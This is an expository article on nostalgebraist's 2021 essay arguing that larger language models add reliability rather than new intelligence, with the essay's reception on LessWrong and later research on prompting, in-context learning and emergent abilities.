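# Nostalgebraist's 2021 post "larger language models may disappoint you" and how its claims held up

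## The post, the argument it answered and its reception

*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* (2021) is an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist about what happens to language models such as GPT-3 as developers make them larger. He drafted it in July 2021 and published it on 26 November 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users often write about artificial intelligence (AI) and its risks. Many of them worried at the time that the first superhuman AI would be a language model of this kind. Nostalgebraist expected larger models to work better and to matter a lot in practice, but he did not think anyone had shown that they were getting smarter.

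### Language models, loss and scaling

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers (its parameters), that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. For any stretch of text the model gives every possible next token a probability, and there are about fifty thousand candidates, by the count in *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, which is the quantity in the definition of language modeling in LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models*:

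P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

Loss, the score that training tries to lower, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit on that token, and one that gave it a probability of one eighth has a loss of 3 bits. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because some text is unpredictable. If a novelist tosses a fair coin to decide whether a character calls heads or tails, no reader can predict the word with better than even odds, so a perfect model would have a loss of 1 bit there. The average of this unavoidable loss is the intrinsic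 entropy of text.

Scaling means training with more parameters, data and computing power, without a new method. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) are the standard example. Both are transformers, the type of neural network used in nearly all language models since. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* that GPT-3 contains "no major new technology" and is basically a scaled-up GPT-2.

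### A heavy user and a critic

nostalgebraist knew these models mainly from using them. He ran a bot on the blogging site Tumblr that wrote its posts with GPT-2, and he moved it to a larger model whenever he could get one: from 774 million parameters (as he remembered it) to 1.5 billion, then to models of 2.7 and 6.1 billion from the open-source group EleutherAI. By the time of the 2021 essay the bot had published 80,138 posts, and for a very long time he had read all of them.

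When OpenAI released its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, nostalgebraist responded at once with *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020). OpenAI had tested the model mostly by few-shot prompting, in which the model is given some solved examples of a task and then an unsolved one to complete, with no change to its parameters. The company's researchers described this as learning, but nostalgebraist found little learning in the results. In one graph, the score on a set of language tests rose between zero examples and one, then stayed almost flat. A second graph, which he had missed on first reading, was more impressive but did not change his mind.

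The arithmetic tests also puzzled him. OpenAI showed GPT-3 50 correct sums before each new one, and he could not see what the fiftieth added that the first 49 had not, unless the point was to rule out some trick version of addition. GPT-3 also correctly used invented words such as "farduddle" in new sentences. He found this result more remarkable than most of the others, but the paper gave it only six trials and very little space. His complaint was more with the paper than with the model, and he later compared the paper to meeting a superintelligent alien and reporting only its IQ score when blackout drunk.

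On 17 December 2021, three weeks after publishing the later essay, nostalgebraist reviewed this older post and stood by most of it. He thought OpenAI's use of the term "meta-learning" for whatever makes extra examples help had caused a lot of confusion. He also still thought the researchers had spent their paper reproducing results that the much smaller BERT could already achieve, when they could have tried GPT-3 on new things.

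Nostalgebraist took back several points. He no longer cared whether the model deserved the name GPT-3, and he called his line about the least interesting transformer paper of 2020 "just wrong". He still believed that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, but he had been surer of this than he had reason to be and had mistaken it for the consensus. His more consequential error was to assume that nobody would take few-shot prompting seriously as a practical technique. He was therefore "blindsided" when OpenAI released its API, a service that lets outside programmers send text to the model and get its continuation back. He admitted that he had reacted the same way to GPT-2. His 2021 essay, drafted when the API was already in use, is far more generous about what people would do with such a model.

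### The enthusiast's argument

The post replies to what nostalgebraist called the enthusiast's argument that scaling models like GPT leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. He credited versions of the argument to two other pseudonymous writers, gwern and bmk, and laid it out in four premises.

1. Loss will keep falling. More computing power and data are enough, and nobody needs a new idea, except perhaps in hardware. So somebody will do it.
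2. Loss could fall all the way to the intrinsic entropy of text. It might instead level off earlier, at patterns too hard for the models to pick up. nostalgebraist saw little evidence either way.
3. Predicting text perfectly would take a large fraction of all human abilities. Some of the text is from textbooks on étale cohomology, a difficult branch of geometry, and a model that cannot write one is losing some accuracy there. The same goes for a round table of leading economists, where the model would have to invent each speaker's arguments and reproduce each one's biases, and for translation between any two languages that any linguist can translate.
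4. Falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

He accepted the first three premises but disagreed with the enthusiasts about the fourth. Even if enough data and computing power would turn a language model into an AGI, the first three premises don't establish how much is enough. nostalgebraist asked how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) developers would have to add before a model became noticeably smarter. If the answer is one, the forecast of falling loss is urgent, since GPT-3 already had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. If it is 100, developers would have to scale up by a factor of 10^100, and the argument has no bearing on anything that will happen.

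In a second version of the same worry, he pointed out that loss is an average over all text, most of which is easy to predict. The abilities people associate with AGI could all depend on the last small reduction in loss before it reaches the intrinsic entropy, a difference so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to distinguish it from noise. Loss could then fall for decades, as the first premise requires, without the models gaining any ability that an enthusiast cares about.

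gwern had seen this gap as well. In a passage that nostalgebraist quotes, gwern says that the theoretical case had always felt "too much like a magic trick", because plenty of algorithms are intelligent in principle and would need a computer bigger than the universe. GPT-3 changed gwern's mind. By gwern's estimate it had cut the loss by about half from GPT-2's level and gained a great deal of world knowledge on the way, which made it natural to ask what a further cut of 30% would bring. gwern's *scaling hypothesis* (2020) leaves the 2020s open between "sigmoid or singularity", a levelling-off or a runaway, depending on investment and on how fast computing power grows.

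The fourth premise therefore depended on whether GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. If it was, there was a trend, and the next model was worth worrying about. Nostalgebraist wrote that this would "complete the circuit"; otherwise, the argument would stay unresolved until more evidence arrived. He argued that the evidence for a meaningful improvement was poor, partly because prompting is a bad way to find out what a model can do, and partly because scale seemed to him to make old abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Instead of prompting, he wanted "ecological evaluation", tests in which training directly rewards the model for using the ability.

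Nostalgebraist never wrote two of the sections meant to make this case. He published the draft because he did not expect to finish it, and he left dated notes describing the missing text. One section would have argued that the standard benchmarks were too easy to reveal further growth in ability. The other would have addressed the feeling that GPT-3 is smarter. He thought people are amazed by whichever GPT they meet first and then attribute what amazed them to that model's size, though a smaller one had most of the same impressive traits. Together, the two sections were to review the evidence that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. He had made that comparison central to the dispute, so the essay gives good reasons to distrust one kind of evidence but only sketches an answer to the rest.

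A third unwritten section would have discussed a suggestion by the scaling researchers Sharma and Kaplan that the structure of text is shaped like a pancake, wide in some directions and very thin in others. Progress might slow once models have learned the wide directions, and nostalgebraist added that the abilities needed for AGI might lie in the thin ones.

Other notes mark claims that he had stopped believing. He warned that he no longer fully endorsed everything in the draft and had flagged this in only a few cases. In July he had written that no one knew how capable GPT-3 really was and that no amount of prompting could reveal it. In November he called the "no one knows" part wrong, because a March 2021 paper had described a better test for GPT-type models, though he knew of no such results for models as large as GPT-3. He also noted that when he wrote his passage on how rarely scale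 produces a sudden new ability, he had not known about BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks whose organizers had already shown some sudden jumps in preliminary results.

### What he forecast

Most of the predictions appear in a short list near the start of the post. The last one below comes from a later passage about a garbled plot summary by GPT-3, in which Dumbledore, the headmaster in Harry Potter, dies and is then alive in the hospital wing.

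- Larger language models will be "highly impactful, but banal".
- They will probably make it possible to automate fully all the routine language tasks that one could almost imagine automating with GPT-3.
- People will make "wonderful new things" with them.
- They will not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 is not. He was inclined to say the same of GPT-2.
- Their abstract reasoning will improve in one sense: users will have less trouble getting text that sounds as if someone had reasoned it out. They will stay weak at this compared with their other abilities, and "little will come of it".
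- They might one day end up as sub-systems in an AGI.
- GPT-4 will make mistakes like the Dumbledore one a little less often, but it will make them.

The title refers to the disappointment of readers who expected a bigger GPT to have a new kind of intelligence. Nostalgebraist himself expected scaling to keep lowering loss, and he wrote that larger models are better at everything, to the point that it is difficult to find any ability in a small model that does not improve with size. He was as impatient with people who shrugged at GPT-3 as with those who were frightened by it. He thought the first group were ignoring a simple recipe for making the machines better, one that worked with "eerie, physics-like regularity".

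None of these forecasts has a date or a number, and some are much easier to check than others. Whether businesses can hand routine language work to a model is a question of fact, and so, more or less, is whether abstract reasoning by language models leads to anything. The claim about being smart in a new way is harder to check, because a determined defender can usually find a faint trace of an ability in a small model and say it was there all along.

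### Reception

LessWrong readers were so hard on the May 2020 post that nostalgebraist seriously questioned whether to keep writing such posts there. They were much kinder to later posts that repeated its arguments, and he said he had no good explanation for the change. When a commenter doubted that the 2021 post repeated anything, he answered that both posts rest on the claim that few-shot results are "philosophically confusing and numerically unimpressive". In 2020 he had concluded that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing, and in 2021 that researchers did not understand what GPT-3 could do and needed other methods to find out.

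The warmest response came from janus, an opponent and self-declared enthusiast whose prompting experiments nostalgebraist had praised. janus called the essay the best post about language models in a long time and agreed that the fourth premise was the crux. Another commenter objected to nostalgebraist's claim that nobody should answer the GPT-3 question lightly because so much depended on a yes, replying that caring about a conclusion does not change the standard of evidence for it. LessWrong also curated the essay, which means the site recommended it to all its readers. The curator thought it might be their favorite thing on GPT-3, and highlighted the ideas that bigger models may just be finding the same knowledge more effectively and that they stay sensible for longer before making the same mistakes.

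A more formal verdict came from the site's annual Review, in which users revisit posts from an earlier year. *The 2021 Review Phase* describes the procedure. Users first nominate posts by voting, then write reviews, then vote again, and a post needs at least one review to reach the final ballot. The guiding questions were whether the posts were good, how their authors could improve them and how they fit together. Scoring forecasts was welcome but optional. 1a3orn won $150 for reviewing their own post about a game-playing AI system, in particular for grading the post's predictions.

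According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, 238 people voted. Users had nominated 452 posts, and 149 of those had received at least one review. nostalgebraist's essay came 33rd (it is number 32 in a list that starts at 0). To award prizes, the organizer used a ranking that tripled the votes of users with at least 1,000 points of "karma", the site's measure of reputation. The top two posts earned $800 each, and nostalgebraist's essay earned a $100 honorable mention. In *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, the organizer described the cutoff for that group as the most arbitrary of all. nostalgebraist also won $200 for his review of another writer's post, about what one could do with twelve more orders of magnitude of computing power.

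Two users briefly reviewed the essay itself. One, a self-described novice in machine learning, had learned from it to distinguish being able to do a task from knowing when to do it, but warned that this recommendation was not much independent evidence because the reviewer had not engaged with the details. The other called it a fine overview and liked the contrast between human children, who develop in stages, and language models, which improve at everything at once. This reviewer also noted that PaLM, a Google model with roughly 500 billion parameters that came out after the essay, seemed to have made jumps on around 25% of the BIG-bench tasks. This was the only newer evidence in either review. It counts against the picture of smooth improvement, but the reviewer gave it one sentence and drew no conclusion from it.

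Neither review went through the forecasts, and it was still early to do so. The results came out on 1 February 2023, about six weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, the first model nostalgebraist had named in a prediction. Voters could still judge whether the essay had helped them understand the models they already had.

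## Prompting as a test of what a model can do

Nearly all the evidence that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2 came from prompting, and nostalgebraist thought prompting was a poor way to find out. He contrasted it with testing whether a mouse can solve a maze. A researcher puts food at the end, and a mouse that can get there will go. Typing a question into GPT-3 provides no comparable incentive to answer correctly. OpenAI trained it to predict how a text continues, and the texts came from thousands of people, many of them ignorant or confused about their subject. A model that always gave the right answer would predict such writing badly. If a prompt looks like a homework forum where a struggling student is about to reply, the most likely continuation may well be a mistake.

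Ecological evaluation tests what a model can do when training rewards success at the task. A researcher can build a game-playing agent that relies on the language model to read text and train the agent by reward, or can fine-tune the model on solved examples of the task. A purist would freeze the model's own parameters first, because fine-tuning might create a new ability. Nostalgebraist doubted that freezing them mattered much. Researchers had matched full fine-tuning by adjusting only the bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each layer, and he took this to mean that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens existing patterns. He found it strange that the people who tested models this way mostly used small ones and had little interest in scale, while the people who cared about scale mostly wrote prompts.

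### Guessing the task and doing it

To score well on a prompt, a model has to pick up which task the writer means and also be able to do it. Ignoring lucky guesses, that gives a rough formula:

score = P(identifies the task) × P(answers correctly, given that it has identified the task)

The chance that a model identifies the task is at most 1, so multiplying by it tends to make the score understate what the model can do. But larger models get better at both identifying the task and doing it, and readers tend to credit the whole improvement to the second. Suppose a small model identifies the task 40% of the time and then succeeds 80% of the time, for a score of 32%. A larger one identifies it 90% of the time and then succeeds 85% of the time, for a score of about 77%. The score more than doubles, though the model's ability to do the task has hardly changed.

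The same formula also allows prompting to understate the effect of scale. If both models identify the task only 40% of the time, but their success rate once they identify it rises from 50% in the smaller model to 90% in the larger, the score rises from 20% to 36%, a gain of 16 points instead of 40. Nostalgebraist argued only that prompting exaggerates the effect, but the published numbers support both possibilities.

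The wording of a prompt adds a lot of noise to test scores. In *GPT Understands, Too*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) asked a small BERT model where places are. It got 31% right when the prompt ended with "in which country?" and a blank, and 51% when the prompt also had "In" just before the blank. A careful tester will therefore try several wordings, but each revision adds some of the tester's own knowledge of language, so the score reflects both the tester and the model. Nostalgebraist also suspected that testers put more of this effort into big models than small ones.

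### GPT-3 against BERT

His first case was OpenAI's own comparison of GPT-3 with BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task in the prompt. BERT-Large averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning and beat GPT-3 on four of the eight tasks. Nostalgebraist thought that either GPT-3 was far more capable than these results could show, or making the network about 500 times larger had brought almost no improvement. In his review of his own May 2020 post, he called the result "an inadvertent argument against prompting".

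The comparison is less clean than he made it sound, because BERT-Large had about 125,000 labelled examples to learn from across the benchmark, while GPT-3 had 256. He replied that some of the individual tasks offer only a few hundred training examples, and that BERT can work with 10 to 100 if the researcher tries hard enough. Even so, part of BERT's score may come from what it learned during fine-tuning. The case does show that a mediocre few-shot score is weak evidence about the limits of a large model.

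He lacked a way to put a GPT in the maze, but Liu and colleagues had already published one. Their method, P-tuning, replaces the words of a prompt with strings of numbers and adjusts those numbers by training until the model answers well. On SuperGLUE, where they also trained the model's parameters, GPTs matched BERTs of similar size and sometimes beat them. These results led nostalgebraist to withdraw his "no one knows".

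Their test of factual knowledge is more useful for his argument because it left the model's parameters unchanged. With hand-written prompts, going from a GPT-2 of 345 million parameters to one of 1.5 billion raised the share of correct answers from 20.3% to 22.8%. With trained prompts, it rose from 46.5% to 54.4%. MegatronLM, a different model with 11 billion parameters, scored 23.1% with hand-written prompts and 64.2% with trained ones. The trained prompts may have encoded which answers are common, since the facts used to train them resembled the test facts. Still, hand-written prompts showed almost no gain in factual knowledge from scale, while trained prompts, a better test, showed a substantial one. This confirms his complaint that prompting understates ability but goes against his suspicion that it overstates the benefit of size.

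### Translation, presidents and sorting

Nostalgebraist had wondered since 2020 what the examples in few-shot translation prompts were for, since a model cannot learn French from a hundred sentence pairs. He found the answer in a blog post by janus, which expanded on experiments from Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021). In these experiments, GPT-3 models translated French into English with different prompts. One prompt copied OpenAI's format. Another, the "simple colon" prompt, had only the word "French", a colon and the phrase, then "English" and a colon. A third described a masterful translator about to translate the phrase flawlessly. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Babbage and Curie are two models from OpenAI's API, with about 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

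| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 | 2.8 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 | 9.8 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 | 9.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 | 9.3 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 | 6.4 |

With the colon prompt, adding ten examples raised Curie's score by a tenth of a point. A single example lowered the score, because the model often treated it as the start of a story to continue. janus looked at the failures of the original prompt without examples and found that in many of them the model had written a blank line or more French and never attempted a translation. The model could already translate, and the examples mostly showed it that translation was the task. Reynolds and McDonell called this task location, as opposed to learning.

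OpenAI had stressed that larger models benefit more from examples. Nostalgebraist compared this claim to praising a friend's hearing because, when she misses something, she always catches it the second time. janus found that larger models also get more out of prompts with no examples.

These experiments cover only one language pair, and they do not show that examples are useless. OpenAI reported a score of 36.4 for a model of about Curie's size with 64 examples, which is higher than any score in the table, but Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test. The last column also fits nostalgebraist's account poorly, because the benefit from size is larger with the better prompts. OpenAI's published figures do fit his account, since the gap between its 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models was 6.9 points with no examples and 1.9 with 64.

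Nostalgebraist's own experiment tested the GPT-2 models on US presidents. OpenAI's researchers had reported that models with 100 million parameters identify every president as George Washington, and that models need about 3 billion to learn the order. Nostalgebraist had seen much smaller models get more obscure facts right, and felt "kind of offended on behalf of smaller ones". He gave the models a list of all the presidents with their dates in office, up to Trump, and recorded the probability of the first token of each new name. The small models seldom put the right name first, but it was often among their top ten guesses, out of about fifty thousand tokens. Looking only at the first guess makes a gradual improvement look like a sudden one. But a long, orderly list that appears all over the internet is a much easier prompt than a question. He warned that his results might not carry over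 to other prompts, and he never finished that part of the post.

janus contributed another case in the comments under nostalgebraist's post. GPT-3 sorted lists of five integers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt written like documentation for Python code. The best prompt contained no extra information about how to sort. janus took this as support for nostalgebraist's impression that GPT-3 has no single store of skills to draw on. Nostalgebraist guessed that there was no sorting procedure inside the model at all, only a compressed memory of many programming tutorials, which the Python prompt happened to match.

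The result has only partly held up. In a later rerun on OpenAI's davinci-002 with lists of ten numbers, accuracy was about 25% with 32 examples and about 60% with none, and formatting the prompt as Python made no difference. Mixtral 8x7B, a newer model, was about equally accurate with all the prompts. Some of the extreme sensitivity to wording may therefore be specific to models from 2020 and 2021.

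### Objections

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, asked why training should reveal a model's abilities any better than prompting does, since fine-tuning or reinforcement learning might also miss an ability the model has. Nostalgebraist agreed that such tests give only a lower bound on ability, but said the same is true of every test. A student who knows the material can easily fail a math exam on a bad day, but one who doesn't know it is extremely unlikely to get full marks. Nostalgebraist argued that training at least pushes a model to use its abilities, because an optimizer that leaves a useful ability unused misses a chance to improve the model's performance.

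This answers Hubinger's point fairly well, but the exam comparison brings back the purist's worry. Fine-tuning is like giving a student a course before the exam, and a student who then passes may have known nothing before the course. Ecological evaluation can therefore overstate what a model could do before fine-tuning.

Another commenter defended few-shot tests as a common standard because anyone can write down some solved examples without being clever, which keeps the amount of help from the prompt roughly constant across tasks. A tester free to use any prompt could get GPT-3 to prove a famous theorem by including the proof in the prompt. That is a real danger, but few-shot examples do not keep the help as constant as the commenter hoped. With ten examples, Curie scored 27.9 or 33.4 depending on how Reynolds and McDonell laid them out.

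janus agreed that most benchmarks were misleading but thought nostalgebraist undervalued hands-on use. In janus's experience, people who had spent a lot of time with GPT-3 understood it better than researchers who had only read the evaluation papers, ecological ones included.

### What training brought out

The largest practical test of his claim was instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a model on pairs of requests and good answers. This turned text predictors into assistants, and about a thousand well-chosen pairs can be enough. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,030 answers without the requests. In head-to-head comparisons with a normally instruction-tuned version, it won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. Without fine-tuning, Llama 2 won 2.4% of the time.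 It won 22.9% when fine-tuned only on poems, and 24.4% with three hand-written rules. The rules made the model stop sooner, made it repeat itself less, and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

None of this could have taught the model how to plan a trip or explain a recipe. Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether the model without instruction tuning assigned a higher probability to the right answer to a request than to a good answer to a different request. It did 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model. This repeats the presidents case on a much larger scale and is strong evidence for nostalgebraist's view, but it concerns ordinary helpfulness and is weaker evidence about hard problems.

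For those, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked at tasks on which small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly improve. They took snapshots of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters during training and tested each by few-shot prompting and after fine-tuning. The tasks included school math problems and multiple-choice exam questions. They described the results with a bent line:

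performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss, B is the floor, A is the slope and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning moved E towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. Snell and colleagues measured how E shifts with the amount of data, then extrapolated back to the handful of examples in a prompt to predict where few-shot performance would begin to improve. In some cases the prediction worked for models trained with four times as much computing power as any they had used.

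So a model that looks hopeless when prompted may be close to competent, as nostalgebraist said. But the bend remains, because below some level fine-tuning on the available data doesn't help much either. Larger models have something that better testing cannot find in small ones. Since the bend moves with every increase in data, there is no obvious point where fine-tuning stops revealing an ability and starts teaching it.

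Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) used the same idea to compare models fairly. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, they gave old and new models the same fine-tuning on the type of task in a benchmark before testing them. Much of the newer models' lead over older ones trained with similar computing power disappeared, because the newer models had mainly been better prepared for the test. Mistaking that preparation for greater ability is close to the error nostalgebraist warned about, though he was writing about larger models rather than newer ones.

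### Whether models learn from the prompt

Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) provided early support for Nostalgebraist's other claim, that examples only identify the task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, they replaced the correct labels in few-shot examples with random ones, and accuracy on classification tasks barely fell. The models were using the examples to identify the format, the kind of text and the range of possible answers. In translation, corrupting the source-language half of the examples also does little harm, but corrupting the target-language half can ruin the output.

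Random labels are easy to ignore, however. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels consistently, marking positive reviews negative and negative ones positive. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels, while large ones followed the swap. The large models may have only located an odd task, "label these backwards", but that is hard to distinguish from learning a rule. The result also suggests that few-shot learning changes with scale, which nostalgebraist had denied.

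GPT-3's results had already shown some sign of this. When OpenAI asked it to recover words with stray punctuation between the letters, it succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. The first jump could be task location, but it is less likely that the model needed the other 99 examples to work out what the task was. janus, whose experiments nostalgebraist relied on, also thought GPT-3 could learn from a prompt. A model that continues a long story has to pick up what the story has established about its characters, and learning from examples is a special case of that.

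The evidence that is hardest to explain as task location comes from Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023) built a test in which a model translates Kalamang using a grammar book, a word list and some sentence pairs. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given all of this in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

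Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) then found that nearly all the benefit of the book came from its translated example sentences, and that its grammatical explanations added little. This suggests the model worked less like a linguist, but it is a problem for nostalgebraist's view of examples. He was right that a hundred sentence pairs could not have taught GPT-3 French, which it already knew. But Gemini did not already know Kalamang, so it must have learned from the sentences in its prompt.

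## Whether scale adds abilities or only makes failures rarer

Nostalgebraist described the effect of scale as "de-noising," in which existing abilities become more reliable and easier to bring out but no fundamentally new ones appear. He held that most of the recent advance in language processing had already happened in the smallest of the new models, such as the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. His Tumblr bot felt a little smarter to him at 6.1 billion parameters than at 774 million. It stayed coherent for more tokens on average, but he could not name one new thing it had learned to do.

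### The argument from the loss

He backed up this impression with an argument about training. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so raising p lowers the loss more when p is small. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss by 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers it by only 0.02. The same gain of one percentage point therefore reduces the loss 35 times as much where the model is weak.

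Nostalgebraist concluded that training improves a model's weakest skills first and spreads extra capacity across all of its skills. If so, larger models should be better at every kind of text, and skills should rarely appear suddenly. A model would go from seeming to understand something 10% of the time to 11%.

Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* describes several exceptions to "better at everything", tasks on which larger models did worse. One was TruthfulQA, a set of more than 800 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Larger models also got worse at predicting how a sentence beginning "few squirrels gather" would end, apparently because they had learned to associate squirrels more strongly with nuts. On some of these tasks, performance improved again in even larger models. The exceptions do little to weaken nostalgebraist's argument,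 since his point about prompting was that predicting human text well sometimes means reproducing human mistakes.

The inference from a convex loss to gradual learning is weaker, because average loss also depends on how often a skill comes up. Suppose a common skill matters for one token in 100 and a rare one for one token in 100,000. Raising the probability of the correct token from 0.50 to 0.51 on the common tokens lowers the average loss by about 0.0002 nats. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.99 on the rare tokens lowers the average loss by less than 0.00005 nats. So performance on a rare skill can stay near zero while the model improves elsewhere, and then rise over a narrow range of model sizes.

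Convexity also doesn't guarantee that a model can learn a skill a little at a time. For example, knowing two of three random bits doesn't help predict whether the sum of all three is odd or even.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a rival account out of tasks like this. They supposed that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each either learned or not, and that training picks them up in order of how often they are useful. If the k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), then after learning n skills a model still has an avoidable loss of roughly

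L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^−α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to model size. Total loss then follows the smooth power law that scaling researchers observe, even though the model learns each skill abruptly.

To check that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether a different set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of 1s. The average loss fell smoothly with more data or parameters, while the loss on individual puzzles dropped suddenly. They also measured the loss on about 10 million tokens of real text in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most it dropped at several.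 They explain this by saying that most tokens depend on many skills at once. Nostalgebraist could equally argue that most tokens improve gradually because most skills do.

Both accounts predict a smooth loss curve, so the curve can't settle whether scale adds abilities or only makes failures rarer. Researchers have to look at the losses that make up the average. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues found hidden breakthroughs when they split a language model's loss by groups of examples.

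### Sudden jumps on benchmarks

In July 2021 nostalgebraist knew of one ability that had appeared suddenly, GPT-3's arithmetic, and he couldn't explain it. In November he added preliminary BIG-bench results, which included two tasks that improved smoothly and two that jumped suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. The total across all tasks also began to rise faster at about that size, though he warned that this depended on which tasks were included.

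When a commenter asked whether a model must at some point gain an ability for the first time, Nostalgebraist answered that the apparent switch from lacking an ability to having it is "almost always an artifact of the map". He said that models go from chance to 1% better than chance, then 2%, and that the improvement has been going on for a while by the time a person notices.

BIG-bench, a benchmark with more than 200 tasks, came out in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected sudden jumps in scores from BIG-bench and elsewhere. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero until 13 billion parameters and then rose sharply. Scores for LaMDA, a Google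 model, did the same at 68 billion. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps helped with math word problems only from about 100 billion parameters.

Their most striking case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance with one example in the prompt, and OpenAI's researchers suspected its architecture was at fault. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested to the architecture. But nostalgebraist thought OpenAI's prompt for this test was severely suboptimal, so PaLM may have been better at working out what the task was.

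Wei and colleagues also found some support for Nostalgebraist's view. On six of the BIG-bench tasks with jumps, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose accuracy was no better than chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with independent probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. For a five-digit sum, as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the expected number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, but the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A test that gives credit only for fully correct answers therefore makes steady improvement look like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

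Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but when they counted wrong digits in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. With enough test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was better than chance. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the right option gets the highest probability and no credit otherwise. So the one exception nostalgebraist had allowed also fits his view.

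Changing the scoring method doesn't remove every jump, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two large collections of exam questions, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, began to rise only once a model's training loss fell below a certain level. The same pattern appeared when the researchers scored the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers.

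### Jumps that depend on the training run

Developers usually train one model of each size, so a jump between two sizes could be partly luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of runs that succeeded rose gradually with model size. Anyone who trained a single model at each size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

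The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. This is hard to explain by the choice of score alone. It also complicates nostalgebraist's picture of an ability that is 10% present, then 11%, because an average of 10% can mean that one model in ten has learned the skill and the other nine haven't. There was also a real threshold in depth, as models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were.

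Retraining a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers ran a more realistic test on Qwen2.5, a family of language models. They randomly reset part of the last layer and the output layer, then continued training, and repeated this 80 times for each mix of data. When 10% of the data was questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the scores of the half-billion-parameter models split into two groups, while the 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored around chance or better. But the lower group scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because those models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Nostalgebraist had warned against confusing a model's ability to answer a question with its ability to work out what the tester wants.

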